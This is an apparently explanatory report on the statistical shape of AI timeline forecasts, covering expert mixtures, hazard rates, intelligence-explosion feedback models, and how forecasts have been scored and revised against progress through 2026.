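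A pause in research can delay the milestone by less than the length of the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses its research while its computing power continues to grow. If this growth doubles the speed of research every year and the milestone is two years away, a one-year pause at the start delays the milestone by only about four months in the model, because the laboratory resumes at twice the speed. If computing power also stopped growing during the pause, the delay would be the full year.

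Which forecast is more useful depends on who is using it. A school system planning its curriculum can't affect the pace of AI, so it needs the unconditional curve. A government considering a pause needs two curves, one with the pause and one without. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend building forecasts around conditional questions like the government's. They argue that officials who know an event has a 20% chance still know little about whether a particular decision would change that chance.

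### Mixing experts

Ord suggested averaging the 2023 curves for remote jobs from *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue in which Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years. They described their curves as very rough. Lognormals with those medians and σ = 1 can stand in for the curves. An equal mixture of the three lognormals has a median of 13 years, the same as Cotra's, but its 80% interval is 2 to 76 years, compared with 4 to 47 for Cotra's lognormal alone.

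A few early years without the milestone would also be only weak evidence about which forecast is right. Three years without it would change the mixture's weights from a third each to 24% for Kokotajlo, 37% for Cotra and 39% for Erdil. The observed speed of AI progress since 2023 is stronger evidence, and it favours the shorter forecasts.

The three curves rest largely on the same kind of model, so equal weights wrongly treat them as three separate views. Kokotajlo and Cotra both relied mainly on models that estimate how much compute AI needs and when it will be available. Erdil gave a 50% chance that such a model captures most of what matters, in which case he would roughly agree with Cotra. Otherwise he expected a much longer wait, since he saw no other clear path to AGI. An equal mixture of the three forecasts therefore puts about five sixths of its weight on compute-based models.

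Erdil's curve can be split into two equally likely scenarios. If one is Cotra's stand-in, which reaches 87% by year 40, the other can reach only about 13% by then for Erdil's overall figure to be 50%. That is an average hazard rate of 0.0035 a year, close to the rates Davidson found while ignoring all visible progress.

The three also treated slowdowns differently. Kokotajlo assumed that governments and companies wouldn't delay AI by more than a year. Cotra included regulation and public-relations worries in a long tail of reasons progress might be slow, and Erdil allowed more for factors he might have missed than for any particular one. Before mixing their curves, an analyst should ask all three for forecasts under the same assumption about slowdowns.

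### One peak or two?

A mixture of two scenarios often has only one peak. Two bell curves with equal weights and the same standard deviation produce two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. With centres in 2029 and 2037 and a standard deviation of three years, the density between the peaks falls only a fifth below them. The stand-ins for Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil also combine into a distribution with a single early peak and a long tail.

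The density f is the hazard rate h times the survival probability S, so its slope is (h′ − h²)S. After a decline, the density can rise again only if h′ becomes greater than h². At a hazard rate of 0.10 a year, for example, the rate must be rising by more than 0.01 each year. A forecaster who draws a second peak should be able to say what would raise the rate that quickly.

An agreement to halt AI development from 2028 to 2038 would be a good reason to give a forecast two peaks, because AI could reach the milestone before or after the halt, with little chance in between. A slowdown in the growth of computing around 2030 is a weaker reason. In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would more likely than not arrive while companies could still scale up by buying more of the available chips, whereas Cotra thought it would more likely come later. But once those chips run short,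 the hazard rate falls and may stay low, which would produce a long tail instead of a second peak.

Even a mixture with sensible weights can have a misleading summary. Epoch AI's weighted average of five models had a median of 2089. Two of the models had medians of 2052 and 2064 and the other three had medians after 2100, so 2089 was not the central estimate of any model. Epoch AI warned that the result depended heavily on the weights and even more on the method of averaging. For forecasts based on judgement, it used the geometric mean of odds and got 2045.

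Someone making a single decision, such as how long a pension fund's investments should run, still needs one curve, and a mixture is the right way to get it. Readers who can look for further evidence also need the separate curves and their weights. Sarma and colleagues argue that officials need to know whether experts disagree about facts, models or values, and that a clear account of the disagreement is more useful than a consensus.

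In the 2023 dialogue, for example, all three participants said they would move their forecasts substantially earlier if AI became much better at transfer learning, such as mastering one kind of video game and then quickly learning another. The combined curve would show only a broad hump, with no sign that one observable development could shift most of it.

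## What shape follows if AI speeds up AI research?

AI that does AI research is one of the few things that could make the hazard rate rise steeply. Better AI does more of the research, which produces better AI sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that this loop could compress years of progress into months. The loop could also fade if improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

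### The feedback equation

Chan and colleagues start from the economic model of research that Davidson used, here applied to software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour speeds up research, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

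dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β

The percentage growth rate is cA^ε. If ε is positive, growth speeds up as software improves, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. If ε is zero, growth is exponential and never ends. If ε is negative, the growth rate falls for ever. With g as the growth rate today, the time until software is M times better is

t = (1 − M^(−ε)) / (εg)

For positive ε, letting M grow without limit gives the end date, T* = 1/(εg). For ε = 0 the formula becomes ln M/g.

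Chan and colleagues' central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so ε is 0.39. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, or a growth rate of about 0.154 a month. The table gives waits in months, counted from the moment AI does all the research.

| ε | Tenfold better | Thousandfold | Millionfold | Infinitely better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 10 | 15.5 | 16.6 | 16.7 |
| 0 | 15 | 45 | 90 | never |
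| −0.2 | 19 | 97 | 482 | never |

If a forecaster doesn't know whether a milestone needs software that is a thousand or a million times better, the date is uncertain by about one month in the first row and by 32 years in the last. The late dates that result without feedback are therefore more spread out than the early dates that result with it.

Real progress would diverge from the curve before the date when the curve reaches infinity. Chan and colleagues treat that date as the point where their model breaks down. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a similar curve to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and population growth had been slowing for decades before it.

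Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that, after full automation, software efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. A milestone that needs a thousandfold improvement would arrive well before those limits had much effect.

### Improvements that arrive at random

The equation gives one date for each set of inputs, but research depends partly on luck. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, replace smooth growth with separate improvements, each of which multiplies A by some factor. The wait for the next improvement is random, with an average proportional to A^(−ε). When ε is 0.39, doubling A shortens the average wait by 24%. The explosion still happens if and only if ε is above zero, but its date is now random because it is the sum of all these waits.

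The spread of dates depends on the size of the improvements. Every row in the next table has ε = 0.39 and the same initial growth rate. Times are in months.

| Size of each improvement | Mean | 5% date | 95% date | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 | 17.9 | practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 | 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 | 31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 | 57.0 | 20% |

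With 1% improvements, the distribution is narrow because hundreds of short waits average out. Tenfold improvements make it wide and right-skewed, because the first wait alone averages 15 months and makes up most of the total. They also give the highest chance of a very early date.

Improvements can vary in size. If the logarithm of the factor follows an exponential distribution, so that small improvements are common and large ones rare, the end date has exactly a gamma distribution. In one case that Li and colleagues simulate, the shape parameter is 7, the median is about 18.5 months and the 80% interval is 11 to 29 months. The hazard rate starts at zero and levels off at 0.36 a month, the rate at which the first improvement arrives, because after a very long delay the first improvement most likely still hasn't come.

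This gives a mechanism for the gamma distribution, which AI Impacts fitted to survey answers without one. But the mechanism is only as credible as the assumed sizes, which nobody has measured.

### Does the date become clearer as it approaches?

In this model, the relative uncertainty about the remaining time never shrinks, because each improvement speeds up all the later waits by the same factor. The remaining process is always a faster copy of the original. For doubling-sized improvements, the remaining time averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 7.1 times. That interval is 10 to 32 months when the expected doubling time is 4.5 months, and 2 to 7 months when it has fallen to one month. The forecast date jumps earlier with each improvement and drifts later between improvements.

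Suppose a government needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time. It would have to start while the expected doubling time was still at least 5.6 months. It therefore makes more sense to tie the start of preparation to the current pace of progress than to a calendar date.

All of this assumes that the forecaster knows ε. Li and colleagues examine how hard it is to learn by imagining an observer who sees every improvement as it happens. The observer has to decide whether progress is accelerating at a stated rate or growing steadily, and may be wrong 5% of the time. If improvements are 1% each, the observer needs to see 130 of them. If progress is accelerating, that takes 6.6 months on average, and the explosion comes 9 to 11 months later. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs to see nine, which takes 17 months, and the explosion comes about one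 to three months later.

Real observers have much less evidence. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday. That shows heavy use of AI in research, but it doesn't measure λ or β.

### When ε might be zero

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate for the ratio r = λ/β with a 90% interval of 0.727 to 2.094. An explosion requires r above 1, and the interval extends well to both sides of 1. Li and colleagues fit a lognormal to the interval, keep β and the initial growth rate as before, and get a 74% chance of an explosion. If there is one, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and 7.4% of waiting more than ten. Including the 26% chance of no explosion raises the median to about 27 months.

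The chance of waiting halves when the length of the wait doubles, and the formula for the end date explains why. Since T* = 1/(εg), the wait is longer than t only if ε lies between zero and 1/(gt). For large t this is a thin strip just above zero. The density of ε hardly changes across it, so the probability is proportional to the width of the strip:

chance of waiting longer than t ≈ constant / t

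The constant is 8.7 months in this example. The area under a curve that falls as 1/t is infinite, so the mean wait is infinite even among cases where an explosion is certain. The mean is finite for any known positive ε, so the infinite mean comes from uncertainty about ε, not from random luck.

The late hazard rate is about 1/t, as it is for a constant but unknown yearly chance with v = 1. So if an explosion is coming but hasn't happened after ten years, the median further wait is about ten more years. The tail is also thicker than a lognormal's. This distribution reaches 10% at about 7 months and 90% at about 89 months, while a lognormal with the same 10% date and median would reach 90% at 45 months.

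Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations, not as forecasts of AI development. Their model doesn't treat compute and data as separate constraints. The interval for r is also disputed. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates.

The 1/t tail describes the date of the infinity, so a forecaster should be careful about applying it to the date of a milestone. If ε is 0.01, the infinity is 54 years away, but software becomes a thousand times better in under four years. With the same lognormal for r, the time to the thousandfold milestone has a 10th percentile of about 7 months, a median of 22 months and a 90th percentile of seven and a half years. This distribution is still strongly right-skewed, but its mean is finite. Its late tail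 comes from negative values of ε, where growth slows down, rather than from values just above zero.

### The AI Futures Model

The feedback equation starts at full automation. The AI Futures Model also covers the years before that, when AI does only part of the research, and it adds growth in compute. Its main quantity is effective compute, and it has three stages:

1. AI takes over coding, until the Automated Coder arrives.
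2. AI improves at "research taste", meaning the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results, until it matches the best human researcher.
3. AI improves itself without needing human researchers.

The same equations apply to all three. Coding labour, compute for experiments and research taste determine research effort. This effort improves software, but at a rate that falls as ideas get harder to find. Better software and more training compute raise effective compute, which improves coding and taste.

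As in the AI 2027 forecast, the program draws every input from a distribution and simulates many histories to get a spread of dates. The most influential inputs for the Automated Coder include the current doubling time of the time horizon, the time horizon that such a system needs, and how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. For the later stages, the most influential input is how fast AI's research taste improves.

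The AI Futures Project's counterpart to a positive ε is a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in research taste are enough to make each doubling of AI's speed-up of research take less time than the one before. With Lifland's inputs in December 2025, this happened in 38% of the histories. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving. The milestones usually arrive even without this singularity, because compute keeps growing, but they arrive later.

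### Why early dates bunch and late dates stretch

Suppose two possible futures differ only in that one needs ten times more effective compute to reach the milestone. The extra requirement delays arrival by eight months if effective compute is growing by 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, and by two years if it is growing by 0.5. Early arrivals tend to occur in futures with fast growth, so differences in difficulty separate their dates by only months, whereas the same differences separate late arrivals by years because growth is slower when they occur.

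Some inputs that speed up or slow down progress before the Automated Coder have the same effect afterward. Across all the histories, 17% had a feedback loop at least as strong as the median assumption behind AI 2027, compared with 35% of those where a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. This correlation widens the distribution for expert-level AI, because a late coder tends to be followed by a slow final stage. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the correlation was right, because so much compute would have accumulated by a late date that the final stage might be extremely fast. That would make the late dates earlier.

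The forecasters then adjust the simulation results by judgement, and much of the far tail comes from this step. In December 2025, Lifland's simulations gave a 90% chance of the Automated Coder by 2062, and he moved that date to 2085. Halstead's simulations gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%.

The adjusted forecasts in the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which assume the fastest feasible pace, were:

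| Forecaster | 10% date | Median | 90% date | 90% date of a lognormal through the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | about 2040 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | about 2040 |

All three curves are right-skewed. Kokotajlo's is very close to a lognormal, while the other two have thicker late tails. The 10% dates are within five months of each other, but the 90% dates are spread over forty years, so the three forecasters disagree mostly about what happens if the milestone doesn't come soon.

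### Three ways to set the requirement

The original model used only time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. It therefore had the same two problems as the AI 2027 forecast. Nobody knows what time horizon is enough, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend is faster than exponential. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa points out that a single input, which describes how the difficulty of doublings changes, could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

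In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more anchors. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In a simple version of the method, uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals, so

T = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These imply 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32 adds less than four months. By contrast, Kokotajlo had been unsure whether the required time horizon was a month or a hundred years.

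The uncertainty then comes from the other two inputs, today's uplift and the doubling time. If today's uplift is 1.2, the top of the range that a METR study found, the wait is 33 months instead of 21. METR thought its figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In April, Anthropic's staff had estimated an uplift of 4, which would make the wait 13 months. The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so if the estimate of that time is equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor, the distribution of dates has a longer tail on the late side.

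One reader of the update objected that no speed-up, however large, shows that a company could do without programmers. If AI can't do some essential task at all, the company still needs people for it, even if AI speeds up all the others. The model avoids this problem by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do rises toward slightly more than 100%, so that AI can eventually do them all. That assumption is reasonable, but the uplift data can't confirm it, and a forecaster who doubts it should put more probability on late dates.

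The other new anchor is revenue. The forecasters relate the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much compute the company uses to serve customers.

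Each forecaster assigned weights to the three anchors, with uplift getting the most, and the model combined the anchors as a mixture. The anchors gave similar dates, and the forecasters became somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts, because all three anchors share the same assumptions about compute and research. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs. In November, the AI Futures Project announced in the title of its next update that the intelligence explosion looked likely in 2027 after all.

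### Diminishing returns

The most basic objection to an explosion is that ideas get harder to find. The feedback equation represents this with β, and a higher β lowers ε. Harder ideas also limit what partial automation can do. If AI doubles research effort once and effort then stays level, software improves twice as fast at first, but the gain fades as the easier ideas run out. The model behind AI 2027 omitted this effect, so a one-off doubling of effort doubled the growth rate permanently. In the AI Futures Model, allowing for diminishing returns and smaller early speed-ups made Lifland's forecast date for a superhuman coder about two years later.

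Strong diminishing returns remove the reason for early dates to cluster, so the median moves later and the early side of the curve becomes less steep. If the forecaster is unsure how strong the diminishing returns are, the late tail also grows.

Automation of AI research can come soon even with diminishing returns, as it does in Kwa's alternative model at METR. In this model, which has eight inputs instead of the AI Futures Model's 33, AI approaches full automation without ever reaching it, and software growth stays slower than exponential. The median date for 99% automation is still 2032. Setting the diminishing-returns parameter β to 0.9, near the top of its range, only moves this to 2034.

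The distribution in Kwa's model has a short late tail, partly because he gave each input a triangular distribution, which assigns no probability to values outside fixed limits. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will have superhuman AI researchers arriving before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Lifland's tail extends to 2070 largely to allow for stalls and for mistakes in the model.

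### Bottlenecks

AI research needs chips for experiments as well as labour, which limits how much extra labour can speed it up. If research speed scales with labour to the power of 0.2, roughly the middle of Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up research only 2.5-fold. Whitfill and colleagues treat compute as the only constraint, but note that their model would stop holding if a software-only explosion began.

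Tasks that only people can do are another possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats an explosion as needing two things to happen fast enough. AI has to need less compute to run, so that the same chips do more research, and it has to take over the remaining human tasks. The slower of the two sets the pace. If each independently had a 74% chance of being fast enough, the chance of an explosion would be 55%. A forecaster who adds this kind of bottleneck should move probability from the early peak to the slower scenarios.

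A company could also divert AI labour from improving AI to other work, such as safety research. In Li and colleagues' model, always diverting half of that labour makes the wait for the explosion 2.6 times as long but doesn't prevent it. Growth becomes exponential instead only if the diverted share rises with capability, reaching 47% when software is ten times better and 85% when it is a thousand times better.

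### Delays

An improvement speeds up research only after somebody has trained and deployed a model that uses it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the generation time, and shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. With a fixed generation time, growth can still be faster than exponential for as long as the loop continues.

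Li and colleagues prove a similar result for their equation. If deployment always takes three months, the AI labour available over the next three months depends only on software that already exists, so progress in that period is finite. The same is true of every later period, so there is no end date, however large r is.

Even a short delay can postpone a milestone substantially. With ε = 0.39, the same starting growth rate and no earlier improvements awaiting deployment, a three-month delay moves the tenfold date from 10 months to about 16, and the thousandfold date from 15.5 months to about 33. The delay slows the fastest scenarios most, because three months hardly matters when software takes years to double. Delays therefore make early dates less likely and leave the late tail much as it was.

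The August version of the AI Futures Model includes the time needed to train a new model, which lowered the chance of a very fast final stage. Halstead suspected other delays that nobody had thought of, so in a random quarter of his simulated histories he set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and expert-level AI. He also set a maximum length for this stage in each history, because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. The maximum was drawn with equal chances from two years, five years, ten years and no limit.

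## Has the record so far favoured any shape?

By late 2026 AI had reached several milestones years or even decades before the median forecast. An early arrival can mean that a forecaster's curve had the wrong shape, or that it had the right shape but was centred on too late a date, and a handful of arrivals are rarely enough to tell which.

### Scoring a curve

The usual way to compare two forecasts is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. In base 2, the unit is the bit. A forecast that gave the outcome twice the probability another did scores one bit more, which is two-to-one evidence in its favour. If a milestone hasn't arrived by time c, a forecast scores log₂ S(c), where S(c) is the probability it gave to the milestone arriving after c.

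Forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects to score −0.88 bits by reporting 70% and −1.10 bits by reporting 90%.

The table scores the Weibull and lognormal curves that both give 10% within two years and 50% within six.

| Outcome | Weibull | Lognormal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival in the first year | 3.2% | 1.8% | 0.8 bits for the Weibull |
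| Arrival in year 7 | 9.5% | 7.1% | 0.4 bits for the Weibull |
| No arrival within 12 years | 10% | 21% | 1.0 bit for the lognormal |
| No arrival within 20 years | 0.4% | 8% | 4.2 bits for the lognormal |

If a milestone arrived in the first year, someone who had thought the two families equally likely should now give the Weibull only a 63% chance. If the Weibull is right, each arrival favours it by 0.17 bits on average, so it would take about 25 independent milestones to reach odds of twenty to one. If the lognormal is right, each arrival favours it by 0.87 bits on average, but nearly all of that comes from waits of more than fifteen years, and even the first AI Impacts survey, published in 2017, isn't that old yet.

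### Where arrivals fall in the forecast

An analyst can also compute F(T), the percentile of each arrival date in the forecaster's own distribution. If the forecasts are well calibrated, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If most are low, the curves were too late. If they cluster at both ends, the curves were too narrow, and if they cluster in the middle, the curves were too wide.

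An analyst who looks only at the milestones that have arrived can be misled. Two years into a set of forecasts with medians of twenty years, every arrival so far must have a low percentile, even if the forecasts are perfect. The analyst has to compare the number of arrivals with the number expected, which is the sum over all the milestones of F(c), the forecast probability of arrival by today. This tests how much probability the forecaster put before today. Among the milestones that have arrived, F(T)/F(c) should also spread evenly between 0 and 1, where T is the arrival time, and checking this tests the shape of the distribution before today.

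If twenty milestones each had a 10% chance of arriving by now, we would expect about two to have arrived. If they were independent, the chance of eight or more arriving would be about 1 in 2,400. But AI milestones depend on the same chips, methods and companies, so one unexpectedly good year can bring eight at once.

### Why a forecast shouldn't drift

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a milestone arrives by the end of 2030, but expects to say 60% next year. The forecaster then has a reason to say 60% now. For any fixed date, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might give later.

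The probability of arrival by a fixed date still changes over time. At a constant hazard rate of 0.05 a year, the chance of arrival within ten years is 39%. After one year without an arrival, the chance by the same date is 36%. The small chance that the milestone arrives during the year, which would raise the figure to 100%, balances this likely decline. The median date, however, moves predictably later for as long as the milestone doesn't arrive.

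Coherence also limits how often a forecaster can make a big move. If someone's probability for an event ever reaches 50%, the event should then happen half the time, so a forecaster who starts at 10% can't reach 50% more than one time in five. In general, the chance of ever rising from p to a higher probability q is at most p/q.

The average Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from 50 years away to five years away over four years, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. How surprising this fall is depends on the shape of the original forecast. An exponential distribution with a median of 50 years puts 13% on the first ten years, so a coherent forecaster had at most a 26% chance of later raising that to 50%. A lognormal with the same median and σ = 0.86 puts 3% on the first ten years, which lowers the maximum chance to 6%.

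The crowd's membership also changes, so its average needn't behave like one coherent person's forecast. The median has moved later as well as earlier, going from 2031 in February 2025 to 2033 in February 2026.

But 80,000 Hours finds that every expert group it reviews has shortened its forecasts in recent years. In 2022, for example, AI researchers expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027. A year later they said 2025, but AI could definitely do it by 2024. Repeated moves in the same direction suggest a shared mistake, such as assuming too low a growth rate or reacting too little to each new result, neither of which is a fault in the family of curves.

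### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own forecasts and those of several groups with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had expected the slowest progress. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to 18 months.

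| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
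| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (AI 2027) | About $65 billion |

Some developments have not come earlier than forecast. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

The outcomes of three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within his intervals, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. If these were 80% intervals, two or more misses out of five would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, so the misses are weak evidence that the intervals were too narrow.

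Todd's explanation is more informative than the count. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and he often forecast a point halfway between it and the old trend. Progress then followed the faster trend. A mixture of the two trends would have put substantial probability on that outcome, whereas a single-peaked distribution centred on the midpoint puts the most probability on a result that neither trend predicts. He had also read test scores on the wrong scale. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

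Most of these forecasts give a level for a certain date, so they test the assumed speed of progress. In mathematics, we can compare forecasts with the date a milestone was actually reached. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous questions with a $1 million prize each, in about 2054. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%. AI solved one such problem in September 2026, 21 months after the survey, and another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

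The table shows the probability that three curves give to an arrival within 21 months.

| Curve | Median of 30 years | Median of 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4.0% | 22% |
| Gamma, shape 1.5 | 1.3% | 16% |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.86 | 0.05% | 11% |

Someone who had used the lognormal with a 30-year median could correct the forecast in two ways. Switching to the exponential with the same median makes the actual result about 80 times as probable. Keeping the lognormal but moving the median to five years makes it about 230 times as probable. The second change scores better only because the five-year median was chosen after the event, and one date isn't enough to tell whether the forecaster's mistake was the shape or the median.

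### The AI Futures Project's two revisions

The AI Futures Project explains its revisions, so readers can see which inputs moved. These were the medians for the Automated Coder:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026, fastest feasible pace | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, the AI Futures Project switched to a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements and added results from three recent models. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. These changes move the centre of the curve but give no reason to choose a different distribution family.

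The longer record doesn't run in one direction either, because Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI had moved later between April 2025 and January 2026.

The group also compares the actual pace of progress with its AI 2027 scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. By August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90%.

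Less than three months later, the forecasters revised their dates again. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025. METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Lifland and colleagues converted the estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). That put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although the quantities graded earlier in the year had been behind it.

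Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, which gave such a speed-up a probability of less than 4%, loses at least 4.6 bits. A model that gave it 20% would have scored at least 2.3 bits better. These figures probably overstate the surprise, because the size of the speed-up is uncertain, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. A fair score would use the probability of an estimate this high, allowing for measurement error, which is greater than the probability that the true speed-up was this large.

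In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. This is AI good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In November the whole group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown. Besides filtering the old model, they tried simpler extrapolations:

| What the forecasters extrapolated | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
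|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |

The first three dates leave out any further acceleration from automation and would be earlier if they included it. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, which would make the second date and possibly the fourth too early.

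Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's error in both its parameters and its structure, but described the analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. In the filtered histories that matched the November estimate, AI's research taste in September was usually higher than the simple extrapolation had assumed, and in the median case it equalled that of a median human researcher. The November estimate is a single figure from one company, and it fits two explanations. One is that the forecasters mainly underestimated AI's research taste, so AI was further along than they had thought and the whole curve should move earlier. The other is that AI's contribution grows more abruptly than the equations allow, so the hazard rate should climb more steeply, which would change the curve's shape.

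Mowshowitz describes several other people who changed their forecasts after the same METR report. Their agreement adds little evidence, because they were reacting to that report.

### When the hazard rate jumps

Before AI, mathematicians appeared to solve famous problems at a constant hazard rate. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal followed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia from the year they were proposed to the year they were resolved. Bergal used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which treats unsolved problems as censored observations. Each time a problem is solved, the method multiplies the survival curve by the fraction of open problems that stayed open. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, or a hazard rate of about 0.006 a year, fitted the result closely.

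The sample has biases. People may remember an old conjecture because someone solved it, or because it was unusually hard. Few of the problems had been followed for more than a few centuries. Still, the fit showed no sign of a coming change.

The rate at which open problems were resolved jumped in late 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. The previous record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

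| Period | Problems resolved | Hazard rate per year, with 100 open at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 to 2025 | Fewer than 32 | Less than 0.01 |
| Best earlier year | 4 | 0.04 |
| Six months to early December 2026 | 32 | 0.77 |

These rates are based on the assumption that new problems replaced the solved ones, so that about 100 were open at any time. If instead the same 100 had been on the list since 1992 and people had solved 31 of them before the wave, then 32 of the remaining 69 were solved in six months, and the rate rose from 0.011 to 1.25 a year. The rate rose roughly a hundredfold on either assumption.

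A database can also mark a problem as solved years after someone solved it. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website listing the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of them years earlier. A later tracker, *Erdős problems in the AI era*, shows the resolved share rising from 35.5% to 47.2%, and it also uses the dates of database updates. This delay matters less for the top 100, because a solution to one of the most-discussed problems in mathematics is unlikely to be forgotten.

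People working alone did not cause the jump. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes a wider count from the same analysis, in which 95 of the top 300 problems were resolved in 2026. AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 88, and people alone resolved seven. If all 300 were open in January, people alone were resolving them at about 2.5% a year.

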